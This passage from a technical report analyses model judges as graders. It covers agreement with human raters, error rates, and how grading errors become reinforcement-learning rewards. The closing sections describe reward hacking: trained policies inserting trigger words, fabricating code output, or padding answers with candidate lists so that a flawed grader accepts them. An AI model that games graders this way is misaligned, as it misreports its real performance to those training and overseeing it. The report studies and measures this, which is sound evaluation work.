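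Thirteen of the 20 disagreements were over whether an answer was fully or only partly right. Many involved relative dates or a missing qualifier. The 93% figure is for agreement on a lenient question, whether the answer was at least partly right. On whether it was fully right, those 13 disagreements remain, so agreement is between 80% and 87%. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the judge was the more generous grader, so the audit can't show whether the judge errs towards leniency or strictness.

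If a scale includes a "not attempted" grade, a judge can also inflate some scores by giving that grade to wrong answers, even if it never marks one correct. Confusing "not attempted" with "incorrect" doesn't change the number of right answers, but it does change the score that SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified report. That score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model with 50 right answers out of 100 scores 50% if the judge marks the other 50 incorrect, and about 67% if it marks them not attempted.

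A judge that scores answers on a finer scale still needs a pass mark to give a yes-or-no result. *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search text and images, has its judge score accuracy from 0 to 5, where 4 means minor issues and 3 means noticeable gaps. Someone has to decide whether either score is good enough to pass.

### Parsing the output

A program then turns the judge's text into a verdict. If the text doesn't fit the expected format, *LiveBrowseComp* retries up to five times and then marks the answer incorrect, which may add a few false negatives. Li and colleagues resubmit the case with a reminder about the format. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents under difficult conditions, avoids most of these formatting problems by using an OpenAI feature that makes the model fill in a fixed form, with "correct", "incorrect" and "uncertain" as the only possible verdicts.

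A parsing error can also reverse a result. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), the judge answers "yes" if the response contains a factual mistake. A program that follows the more common convention, where "yes" means correct, would count every such response as correct.

The order of the fields also matters, because a language model writes its output from start to finish. *DeepStress* puts the explanation before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect the decision. Li and colleagues put the verdict first, so the explanation can only justify a decision the judge has already made.

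### Repeated runs

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so some developers run it several times. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) averages three GPT-4o scores, each from 0 to 100, and reports that the three usually differ little. When the verdict is accept or reject, developers can take a majority vote instead.

Suppose a judge accepts a particular wrong answer with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. A majority of three accepts it with probability

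3p² − 2p³

If a judge wrongly accepts an answer in 20% of independent runs, a majority vote of three runs lowers the chance of a false positive to about 10%. If it wrongly accepts the answer in 80% of runs, the vote raises that chance to about 90%. Voting therefore helps only when the judge is wrong less than half the time. If the judge's prompt leads it to accept lists of candidate answers, more runs will not help.

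Requiring all three runs to accept an answer cuts the chance of accepting a wrong one from 20% to 0.8% in the first case, but it also rejects more right answers. Requiring only one run to accept raises the chance to about 49%. *DAGent* (2026), a study of web-research agents, uses GPT-4o-mini to grade every answer and GPT-4.1 to break ties in borderline cases. A second model can correct some of the first model's systematic errors, but only in cases classed as borderline.

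### Information the judge doesn't have

A judge usually can't correct a wrong reference answer, and many prompts forbid it to try. *TruthRL* tells its judge to take the reference as always correct, *MC-Search* tells its judge not to assess whether the reference is correct, and *DeepStress* tells its judge not to attempt the problem. These instructions stop the judge from replacing the reference with its own wrong answer, but they make it reject correct answers whenever the reference is wrong.

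At one stage in building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted too much. A judge given only the stored answer cannot identify such questions.

Questions with several valid answers need extra material in the judge's prompt. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of training search agents, reuses Song and colleagues' wording and adds that matching any one of several reference answers is enough, which works only if someone has listed those answers. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* also gives the judge a source passage, so that it can accept a valid answer that differs from the reference answer.

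Most judges also don't see how a model got its answer. A lucky guess, a fact remembered from training and a careful search all get the same verdict if they lead to the same answer. Shi and colleagues make this point about memory systems, where a good guess from partial information can hide a failure to store the fact. *MC-Search* is an exception because its judge can also receive the model's intermediate steps and compare them with reference steps.

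### GPT-4.1 as a fixed grader

Public benchmarks have a reason to keep the same grader, because scores from different months need to be comparable. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that changes in the live web don't affect results. GPT-4.1 compares each final answer with the reference. Both the questions and this grading method come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. *DeepStress* also uses GPT-4.1 to judge final answers.

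Scores can change when the judge's prompt or reference answers change, even if the judge model stays the same. Haas and colleagues revised both the prompt and the references for SimpleQA Verified. On the same 1,073 questions, adding accepted ranges for numeric answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

Later papers using BrowseComp-Plus have also changed the grader. *DAGent* keeps the benchmark's judging protocol but uses GPT-4o-mini for most of the grading. *ContextBudget* uses Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reworded prompt. The paper reports that two judges with identical prompts differed by less than 1%, but that doesn't show how either compares with GPT-4.1. Small differences between the scores in these papers could therefore come from the graders.

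If a company withdraws a model it sells access to, nobody outside the company can run that grader again. Naming an exact version, as Li and colleagues do with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, records which grader produced the scores but doesn't keep it available. Open models are safer because anyone can store a copy. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and eight other judges with human labels and found that GLM-5-Chat matched the labels most closely.

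Any replacement grader will have its own error rates, and no fixed adjustment converts the old scores into new ones. Suppose the old grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, while the new one accepts 5% and rejects 20%. The score of a model that gets half its answers right drops from 50% to 42.5%, a loss of 7.5 points. The score of a model that gets 80% right drops from 74% to 65%, a loss of nine points. To make the scores comparable, the new grader would have to mark the old responses, which is possible only if someone saved them. Otherwise the old models have to answer the questions again, and their developers may have withdrawn some of those models too.

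## How often model judges agree with human graders

Model judges and people usually agree on about 80% to 95% of accept-or-reject verdicts, but agreement varies a lot with the material. When GPT-5.4 scored one university chatbot's answers on a three-point scale, it gave the same score as the human raters only 42% of the time. Some judges reject many answers that people accept, while others are too generous.

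### GPT-4.1 on the work of agents

BrowseComp-Plus and *DeepStress* both use GPT-4.1 as a judge, so how far to trust their scores depends partly on how often it agrees with human graders. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) tested it as a judge of agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the agent handles customers' requests. In ToolSandbox, it does jobs such as sending messages, setting reminders and converting currencies. Another model played the user, sometimes as an expert and sometimes as a beginner who gives vague instructions.

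Chong and colleagues wrote the subgoals of each task as short statements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 read the conversation and the agent's tool calls, then decided whether the agent had achieved each subgoal. The researchers ran the judge several times on every subgoal and kept the majority verdict. Human annotators then labelled the subgoals as a success, a failure or ambiguous. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators, with the number of subgoals in brackets.

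| Model behind the agent | τ²-bench airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

Each figure comes from a small sample of nine or ten tasks. On 31 subgoals, a kappa of 0.92 means the judge and the human disagreed exactly once, because two disagreements would lower kappa to 0.87 or less. A kappa of 0.84 on 42 subgoals allows at most three disagreements. For the GPT-5 agents, the judge and the human therefore agreed on about 95% to 97% of the 73 subgoals.

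That percentage is probably a little too high, because Chong and colleagues counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. They don't report how many there were. Leaving those cases out would have been fairer, since a person who can't decide gives no evidence that the judge was right. The figures also come from a majority vote over repeated runs of GPT-4.1, so a benchmark that runs it once per answer may get somewhat less reliable grades.

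Agreement was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged agents that also ran on GPT-4.1. Kappa can fall simply because an agent succeeds at nearly everything, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the low agreement. If each kappa compares the judge with one human label per subgoal, the rounded values imply that the judge disagreed with people on at least 9 of the 77 subgoals (about 12%) for GPT-4.1 agents and at most 10 of the 197 (about 5%) for the other three agents combined.

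One possible reason is that a judge tends to accept its own model's mistakes as correct. But Chong and colleagues don't report whether the judge was more lenient or stricter than the human graders, and a sample of 19 tasks could easily include a few unusually hard ones.

These subgoals are also quite different from the short answers in a search benchmark. Cancelling a particular reservation leaves a tool call in the record, and under its prompt, the judge must mark the subgoal incomplete if the necessary call is missing, however good the agent's reply sounds. The judge therefore has less to interpret than when it grades a partly right answer. So the high kappas are only indirect evidence that GPT-4.1 grades search answers well, and *EvoBrowseComp* found a better judge for those.

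### Four more judges and their error rates

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of legal answers. The questions came from a public portal where South Korea's National Fire Agency answers queries about fire-safety rules. The judge received the question, the agency's answer and a model's answer, and had to reply 1 if the model's answer was acceptable and 0 if not. GPT-4o had also written the answers that people checked.

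*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting records. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran as an agent, judged the agents' work on 90 of the tasks. It opened the files the tested agent created or changed and gave a verdict on each item in a list of criteria, without seeing a reference answer. Human annotators graded 290 of the same decisions without seeing the model's verdicts. The comparison uses the 278 decisions that had a majority label or, where only one person graded, that person's label.

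Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, used a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B to build a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions as 0, 1 or 2 for correctness. The researchers repeated the comparison with answers from the uncompressed model.

The next table lists these studies with the climate-report and memory studies from the previous section. The error rates use the definitions from the start of the report.

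| Study | Judge | Material | Sample | Agreement | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Subgoals, GPT-5 agents | 73 | 95–97% | 0.84, 0.92 | – | – |
| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Subgoals, GPT-4.1 agents | 77 | 83–88% | 0.71, 0.60 | – | – |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o | Legal answers | – | 88.3% | 0.74 | 3.2% | 15.0% |
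| Koc and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | Single criteria | 278 | 89.9% | 0.75 | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Policy answers, compressed model | 43 | 41.9% | 0.144 | – | – |
| Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Policy answers, full precision | 43 | 69.8% | 0.463 | – | – |
| Mankour and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Climate reports | 330 | 78.2% | 0.57 | 11.5% | 31.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Memory answers | 100 | 93% | 0.847 | – | – |

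Chae and colleagues give their errors as shares of all answers, so the false-positive and false-negative rates have to be calculated. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. People rejected 28.0% of the answers, so the false-positive rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%. They accepted 72.0%, so the false-negative rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15.0%. The kappa of 0.74 also follows from these shares.

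The rows for Farinas and colleagues look worse partly because the scale has three points, which gives two graders more ways to differ. Their kappa is weighted so that a one-point gap counts half as much as a two-point gap. The row for Mankour and colleagues counts only "correct" as acceptance, while the row for Shi and colleagues also counts "partially correct", which may explain part of the 15-point difference in agreement between those two rows.

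Agreement and kappa don't show whether a judge's errors are mostly lenient or strict. In the legal and *ShellBench* rows, agreement is 88% in one and 90% in the other, and the kappas are almost identical. But GPT-4o accepted 3% of the wrong legal answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 16% of the *ShellBench* criteria that people failed. GPT-4o also rejected right answers about twice as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did.

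### How well people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.75 is easier to interpret next to the agreement between two people on the same material. Two of the legal study's authors rated its answers independently and reached 0.88, and the two people who labelled answers for Tran's study of containment reached 0.86. Model judges therefore come fairly close to human consistency on accept-or-reject decisions but don't yet match it.

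The comparison in the legal study slightly favors the two human raters. They had the relevant legal documents as well as the agency's answer, while GPT-4o had only the answer. The missing documents could explain some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.88.

Human graders agree much less when the criterion is vaguer. Farinas and colleagues had their three raters score answers on correctness and on *groundedness*, meaning whether the university's documents support the answer. On groundedness, all three gave the same score to 90% of answers, and the kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.87. On correctness, they were unanimous on only 56%, and the average kappa was 0.60. The raters often disagreed about whether an answer was partly right (1) or fully right (2).

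GPT-5.4 did worse than the human raters on both measures. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.40 on groundedness and 0.144 on correctness. The difficulty of the task can explain some of the low correctness figure, but another person would still have been a much better substitute for a human rater than GPT-5.4 was.

Model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with human graders. Farinas and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B on the full-precision answers and measured agreement among the three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Alpha for correctness was 0.71 among the judges and 0.64 among the three people. But GPT-5.4's kappa with the human consensus on those answers was only 0.463. Models that learn from similar text may make similar mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that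 they are right.

### What makes agreement rise or fall

Much of the disagreement between model judges and human graders comes from differences in how detailed the answers are. Chae and colleagues read the cases where the two disagreed. The judge often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. It often rejected right answers that were more specific than the agency's own brief answer. It could also reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but less complete than the reference.

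The prompt may have encouraged this by asking whether the answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", meaning the reference answer. A judge that applies this instruction strictly will penalise departures from the reference, even harmless extra detail.

The judges in the memory and SimpleQA studies had similar trouble with dates and numbers. Setting an accepted range in advance can settle whether a number is correct, but someone still has to decide whether an answer like "last spring" is precise enough for the question.

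The quality of the answers may matter as well. When Farinas and colleagues switched from the compressed model to the full-precision one, the human correctness score rose from 1.240 to 1.434 out of 2. The number of answers on which GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus rose from 18 of 43 to 30. Agreement on groundedness barely changed, at 28 and then 29 of 39 answers. (The other four questions were attacks that a filter blocked before the chatbot could answer.)

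Farinas and colleagues conclude that agreement on correctness improves as answers get better. This is plausible, because a chatbot's poor answers are often half right, and half-right answers are the hardest to score. But the comparison covers only two sets of 43 answers, and the two set-ups also used different hosting services and document-retrieval code.

If the pattern is real, it makes comparisons between models less reliable. Human graders scored the full-precision model 0.19 points higher than the compressed one. GPT-5.4 scored it only about 0.04 points higher, giving it an average of 1.481 over three runs and the compressed model 1.442. A university that relied on GPT-5.4's scores could conclude that the compressed model was almost as good. Farinas and colleagues therefore recommend checking compressed models with human graders.

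The kind of criterion also affects agreement. Koc and colleagues separate correctness criteria from safety criteria, which check that the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. The judge agreed with people on about 90% of each kind, but people confirmed 54 of its 63 fails on correctness criteria and only 10 of its 17 on safety criteria. Kappa is about 0.78 for correctness and 0.61 for safety.

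Some safety criteria depend on what an answer leaves out. In one task, the agent's plan had to keep a child's school pickup covered, and a plan that didn't mention the pickup failed. A model judge and a human grader could easily disagree about whether such a plan is unsafe or just incomplete, though Koc and colleagues don't explain the individual disagreements.

A larger judge is probably better on the same task. On the climate answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the exact human grade more often than Llama 3.1 8B did. But the material can matter more than the model. GPT-5.4 is much newer than Llama 3.3 70B, but its kappas on the policy answers are far below the older model's kappa on memory answers. A judge's kappa on one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to its kappa on another.

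### From single criteria to whole tasks

In *ShellBench*, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median task has 7.5 criteria. High agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee high agreement on whole attempts, because the errors add up. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and the errors are independent. An attempt that meets all eight of its criteria then passes with probability

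0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

The judge would fail about 15% of perfect attempts, even though it is right about 98% of the criteria in them.

Lenient errors affect all-or-nothing grading less. If the same judge misses 16% of violations, an attempt that breaks one of eight criteria passes about 14% of the time, because the judge must miss that violation and pass the other seven criteria. An attempt that breaks two passes only about 2% of the time. All-or-nothing grading therefore rejects most bad attempts, but also many good ones. Chong and colleagues mostly report the share of subgoals an agent achieved, so a single mistaken verdict removes only part of the agent's score.

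Koc and colleagues also make grading stricter by counting an attempt as not passing if the judge finds one criterion ambiguous, even if it fails none. They didn't collect human verdicts on whole attempts, so the true error rate for a task is unknown. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

That instability matters at the top of the *ShellBench* table, where GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. Random errors largely average out over thousands of attempts, but a small systematic preference for one model would be enough to change the order. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, and the human check doesn't show whether it graded its own attempts differently from the other models'.

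Some harsh results come from the grading criteria rather than the judge. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts had the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the source files, which the criteria required. A person applying the same criteria would have failed them too. The pass rate therefore greatly understates how often the recommendation was right.

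### Whether judges rank models correctly

A judge that inflates every model's score by the same amount can still rank the models correctly. But the 10-point scoring errors that Thakur and colleagues found would matter a great deal if they differed between models.

Farinas and colleagues had their three judges score seven models on the exam-policy questions. The judges ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. All three judges, including GPT-5.4 itself, put GPT-5.4 first. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it led the next model by 0.067 points, less than the variation of about 0.08 between repeated runs, so the test can neither confirm nor rule out a preference for its own answers.

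The judges agreed less on the size of the gaps between models. GPT-5.4's combined scores for groundedness and correctness ran from 1.173 for the weakest model to 1.833 for the strongest, a range of 0.66, compared with about 1.0 for the other two judges. It scored the weakest model higher than they did and the four strongest slightly lower. GPT-5.4 also gave a small estimate of the gain from the full-precision model, so in both comparisons it understated the difference between weak and strong answers.

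Word-overlap scores can rank models very differently from a model judge. Chae and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that takes word order into account. With the right legal documents in the prompt, Qwen3-8B had the highest overlap of five models, at 39%, but the judge accepted only 18% of its answers. GPT-4o's own answers had an overlap of 26%, and the judge accepted 59% of them. The human check covered only GPT-4o's answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on the other four models.

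Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, also found that a model judge and token F1 ranked systems differently. They tested 16 systems for storing and retrieving an agent's past actions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. MemoryBank, which stores summaries of the agent's record, ranked second by token F1 and seventh by the judge. MemoRAG, which retrieves passages using a stored overview, ranked tenth by token F1 and third by the judge.

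Zhao and colleagues tested whether scores on the questions reflect useful memory. They paired the same agent with each of six memory systems and measured how often it completed tasks in TextWorld, a text-based game, and Spider2, a set of database problems. The correlation between question accuracy and task success was 0.96 for TextWorld and 0.98 for Spider2. Such high correlations would be unlikely if the judge had been grading answers almost at random.

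The correlations support the broad order of the systems, but they are weak evidence about close rankings or about whether the scores are too high. A judge that accepted the same fraction of wrong answers from every system would raise all the scores without reducing the correlation much. The game result also depends heavily on the gap between the two systems that scored above 30% on the questions and the four that scored below 14%. A fairly inaccurate judge could have separated those groups.

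### Whether the errors are lenient or strict

Judges are most clearly too strict when they compare long answers with an expert's answer. In the legal study, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 12 answers for every one that it wrongly accepted. People accepted 72% of the answers, but GPT-4o accepted 62%, even though it was grading its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also strict on the climate reports when only "correct" counted as acceptance. In both studies, an answer could be true but not complete enough.

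GPT-5.4 graded the exam-policy chatbot leniently. On average, it scored the compressed model's answers about 0.20 points higher than the human graders did on correctness, but only 0.035 points higher on groundedness. The correctness gap seems to have been much smaller for the full-precision model, at about 0.05 points, which suggests that GPT-5.4 gave too much credit to poor answers in particular.

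Koc and colleagues chose the *ShellBench* sample partly by the judge's verdict, so its mix of passes and fails may not match the benchmark's. The sample contains 12 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails, but the errors may be less balanced across the full benchmark. The sampling has little effect on the share of the judge's passes, or of its fails, that people confirmed, but it can greatly change the false-positive rate, which depends on how common passes and fails are in the full benchmark.

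The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many safety violations the judge misses. In the sample, people overturned three of its 84 safety passes and seven of its 17 safety fails, so it missed three of 13 violations, or 23%. But passes made up 83% of the sampled safety verdicts, compared with 94% in the full results. Out of 1,000 typical safety verdicts, 940 would be passes, about 34 of them wrong, and 60 would be fails, about 35 of them right. The judge would therefore miss about half of the roughly 69 violations that people would find. This estimate depends on only three wrong passes, so the true share could be much lower or higher, but it shows how a judge can miss many violations even when nearly all of its passes are correct.

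I think whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than human graders depends mainly on what it has to decide. Judges tend to be strict when deciding whether a detailed answer is as complete as an expert's, and are more likely to be lenient when an answer is poor but plausible or when violations are rare. The strictness in the legal and climate studies may not carry over to short factual answers, which leave less room for disputes about completeness. The available kappas for GPT-4.1 don't show whether it is stricter or more lenient than human graders.

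## How a grading error becomes a training signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train a model on graded answers. It compares each attempt at a question with the model's other attempts at the same question, so accepting a wrong answer also changes how strongly training favours the right answers to that question.

### From verdicts to advantages

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, describes training as a series of rounds, in which each updated policy writes the next group of answers. The direction and strength of an update depend on each rollout's *advantage*:

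advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the grader accepts a share q of the group, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Training makes the whole rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so wrongly accepting a search agent's answer also reinforces the searches that led to it.

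If the grader accepts every answer in a group, or none of them, all the rewards equal the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a policy answers a question eight times. Two answers are strictly correct, three are padded lists that contain the reference answer, and three are errors that don't mention it. Strict grading accepts two, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Containment grading accepts five, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

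| Rollouts | Strict reward | Strict advantage | Containment reward | Containment advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Three padded lists | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Three plain errors | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

Strict grading discourages the lists as much as the plain errors, whereas containment grading encourages them as much as the correct answers. Containment grading also cuts the advantage of a correct answer by more than half. The policy will still learn to make fewer plain errors, because their advantage is much lower than under strict grading, but it won't learn to prefer a correct answer to a list, because both get the same reward.

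### Errors that fall at random

The effect of a grader's mistakes is easiest to work out if they are random. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one with probability a. The expected gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Cai and colleagues write the expected reward as a + (1 − a − b) × the true reward, where a is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and b is the probability that it rejects a correct one. The gap, 1 − a − b, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flips a coin. The constant a raises every expected reward equally, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Rescaling the rewards first can't restore the lost signal, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the rescaling.

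*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines J as 1 − a − b and shows that the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The formula matches the group of eight. Containment accepted three of the six wrong answers, so a is 0.5, and rejected no right ones, so b is 0. The gap is therefore 0.5 / 0.484, or 1.03. Under strict grading, J is 1 and the gap is 1 / 0.433, or 2.31.

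The derivation needs two assumptions, which Cai and colleagues state. The error rates must be the same for every question and response, and given whether an answer is right, the grader's error must not depend on anything else the policy wrote. Errors decided by a coin flip would meet both conditions, but containment violates both because it accepts a wrong answer only if that answer mentions the reference.

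If the assumptions hold, Rad and colleagues' model predicts the course of training. It follows p, the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers disappear when J is above zero, the policy drifts when it is zero, and right answers disappear when it is below zero. As long as J is positive, random errors therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

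By this measure, the strict and lenient cut-offs for the climate-report judge would make almost equally good rewards. J is 0.57 if only "correct" counts as acceptance and 0.59 if "incomplete" counts too, even though the strict cut-off understates the true score and the lenient one overstates it.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They reversed the verdicts of the programs' tests at fixed random rates, used groups of eight rollouts and repeated each run five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After two passes through the training data, the results were:

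| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training. Rad and colleagues draw no conclusion about that.

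The two runs with J at 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues link this to their prediction for late training, but that prediction is for faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they found. The σ in their formula explains the result better. For a policy that is right 13% of the time, J / σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, because a grader that accepts few answers gives each accepted one a large advantage. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because many of them would have no accepted answer.

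On easy questions, the formula implies that false positives do less harm than false negatives. If the policy is right 90% of the time, J / σ is 2.3 for a grader that accepts half the wrong answers and 1.0 for one that rejects half the right ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums with long decimals. OLMo3-7B, another open model, reached 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives, against 93.5% with an accurate grader. But the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better with false negatives, at 84.1% against 82.2%. So the difficulty of the questions may partly determine which error does more harm, but it can't be the whole explanation.

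The prediction that random errors only slow learning also depends on the training set-up. Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the policy then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves it with more wrong answers, which more training wouldn't remove. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in its experiments. Those runs had a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, but they didn't use clipping, the usual limit on how far an update can move the policy. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

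The effect of grading errors also depends heavily on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was 0.4.

The Qwen result may exaggerate how much noise training can tolerate. In other work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.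 Researchers still disagree about the cause, but 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira and colleagues call an error *systematic* if it depends on the question or the response. The policy can then learn to write responses that trigger the error, so the error rate changes during training. To test this, they built specific mistakes into an otherwise accurate grader and trained both models on the decimal sums for 500 steps. The scores are the percentages of 500 new sums answered correctly.

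| Mistake built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct working. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and then invented its output. Both words guarantee a reward, but "python" brought with it a way of answering that gives wrong sums.

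When the grader accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every group then had identical rewards, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. It started with a lower false-positive rate but produced worse policies, probably because it pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

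The grader's error rate can change in the same way in the group of eight. Suppose training under containment removes all the plain errors but leaves two correct answers for every three lists. The containment score rises from 62.5% to 100%, while the share of strictly correct answers rises only from 25% to 40%. The grader's false-positive rate rises from 50% to 100%, and the policy stops learning because every answer is now accepted. If the grader had accepted the same number of wrong answers at random, correct answers would have kept an advantage over every kind of wrong answer.

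The lists might even replace the correct answers. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common kind of right answer eventually crowds out the other kinds. They derived this for right answers, but the same mathematics should apply to lists if the grader always accepts them, because lists then earn the same reward as right answers.

This is also why the two cut-offs for the climate-report judge could train very different policies, even though they have almost the same J. The lenient cut-off accepts more incomplete answers, and a policy can learn to write them.

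### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can only learn from responses it produces, so a systematic error may stay harmless if the policy rarely triggers it. Egashira and colleagues examined this with three-word phrases. For each phrase they measured how often it appeared before training and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that an accurate grader would give to the responses containing it. They then trained OLMo3-7B with a grader that accepted any response with the phrase. Four of the runs were:

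| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage were part of correct working, so the policy kept solving many of the sums while it learned to use them. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but was rarer. Egashira and colleagues explain that the rewards for correct answers don't reinforce a rare phrase of this kind, so it becomes less frequent. The policy learned to solve the sums without it.

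The padded lists make up three of the eight rollouts in the group and have a strict advantage of −0.58. They resemble "reason step by", which was common and led to collapse. Unlike that fixed phrase, which works on every question, a list passes only if it contains the question's reference answer. The policy still has to find or remember plausible candidates, so training on containment probably preserves more knowledge than the "python" run did, even if it stops the policy from committing to an answer.

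Training can also make a grading error common even if it was too rare to notice beforehand. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which a judge scores bad outputs higher than good ones by a margin γ. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If 1% of outputs are bad before training, 60% are bad afterwards when βγ is 5, and more than 99% when βγ is 10. A check of 100 outputs before training would contain about one bad output, so the judge would look accurate.

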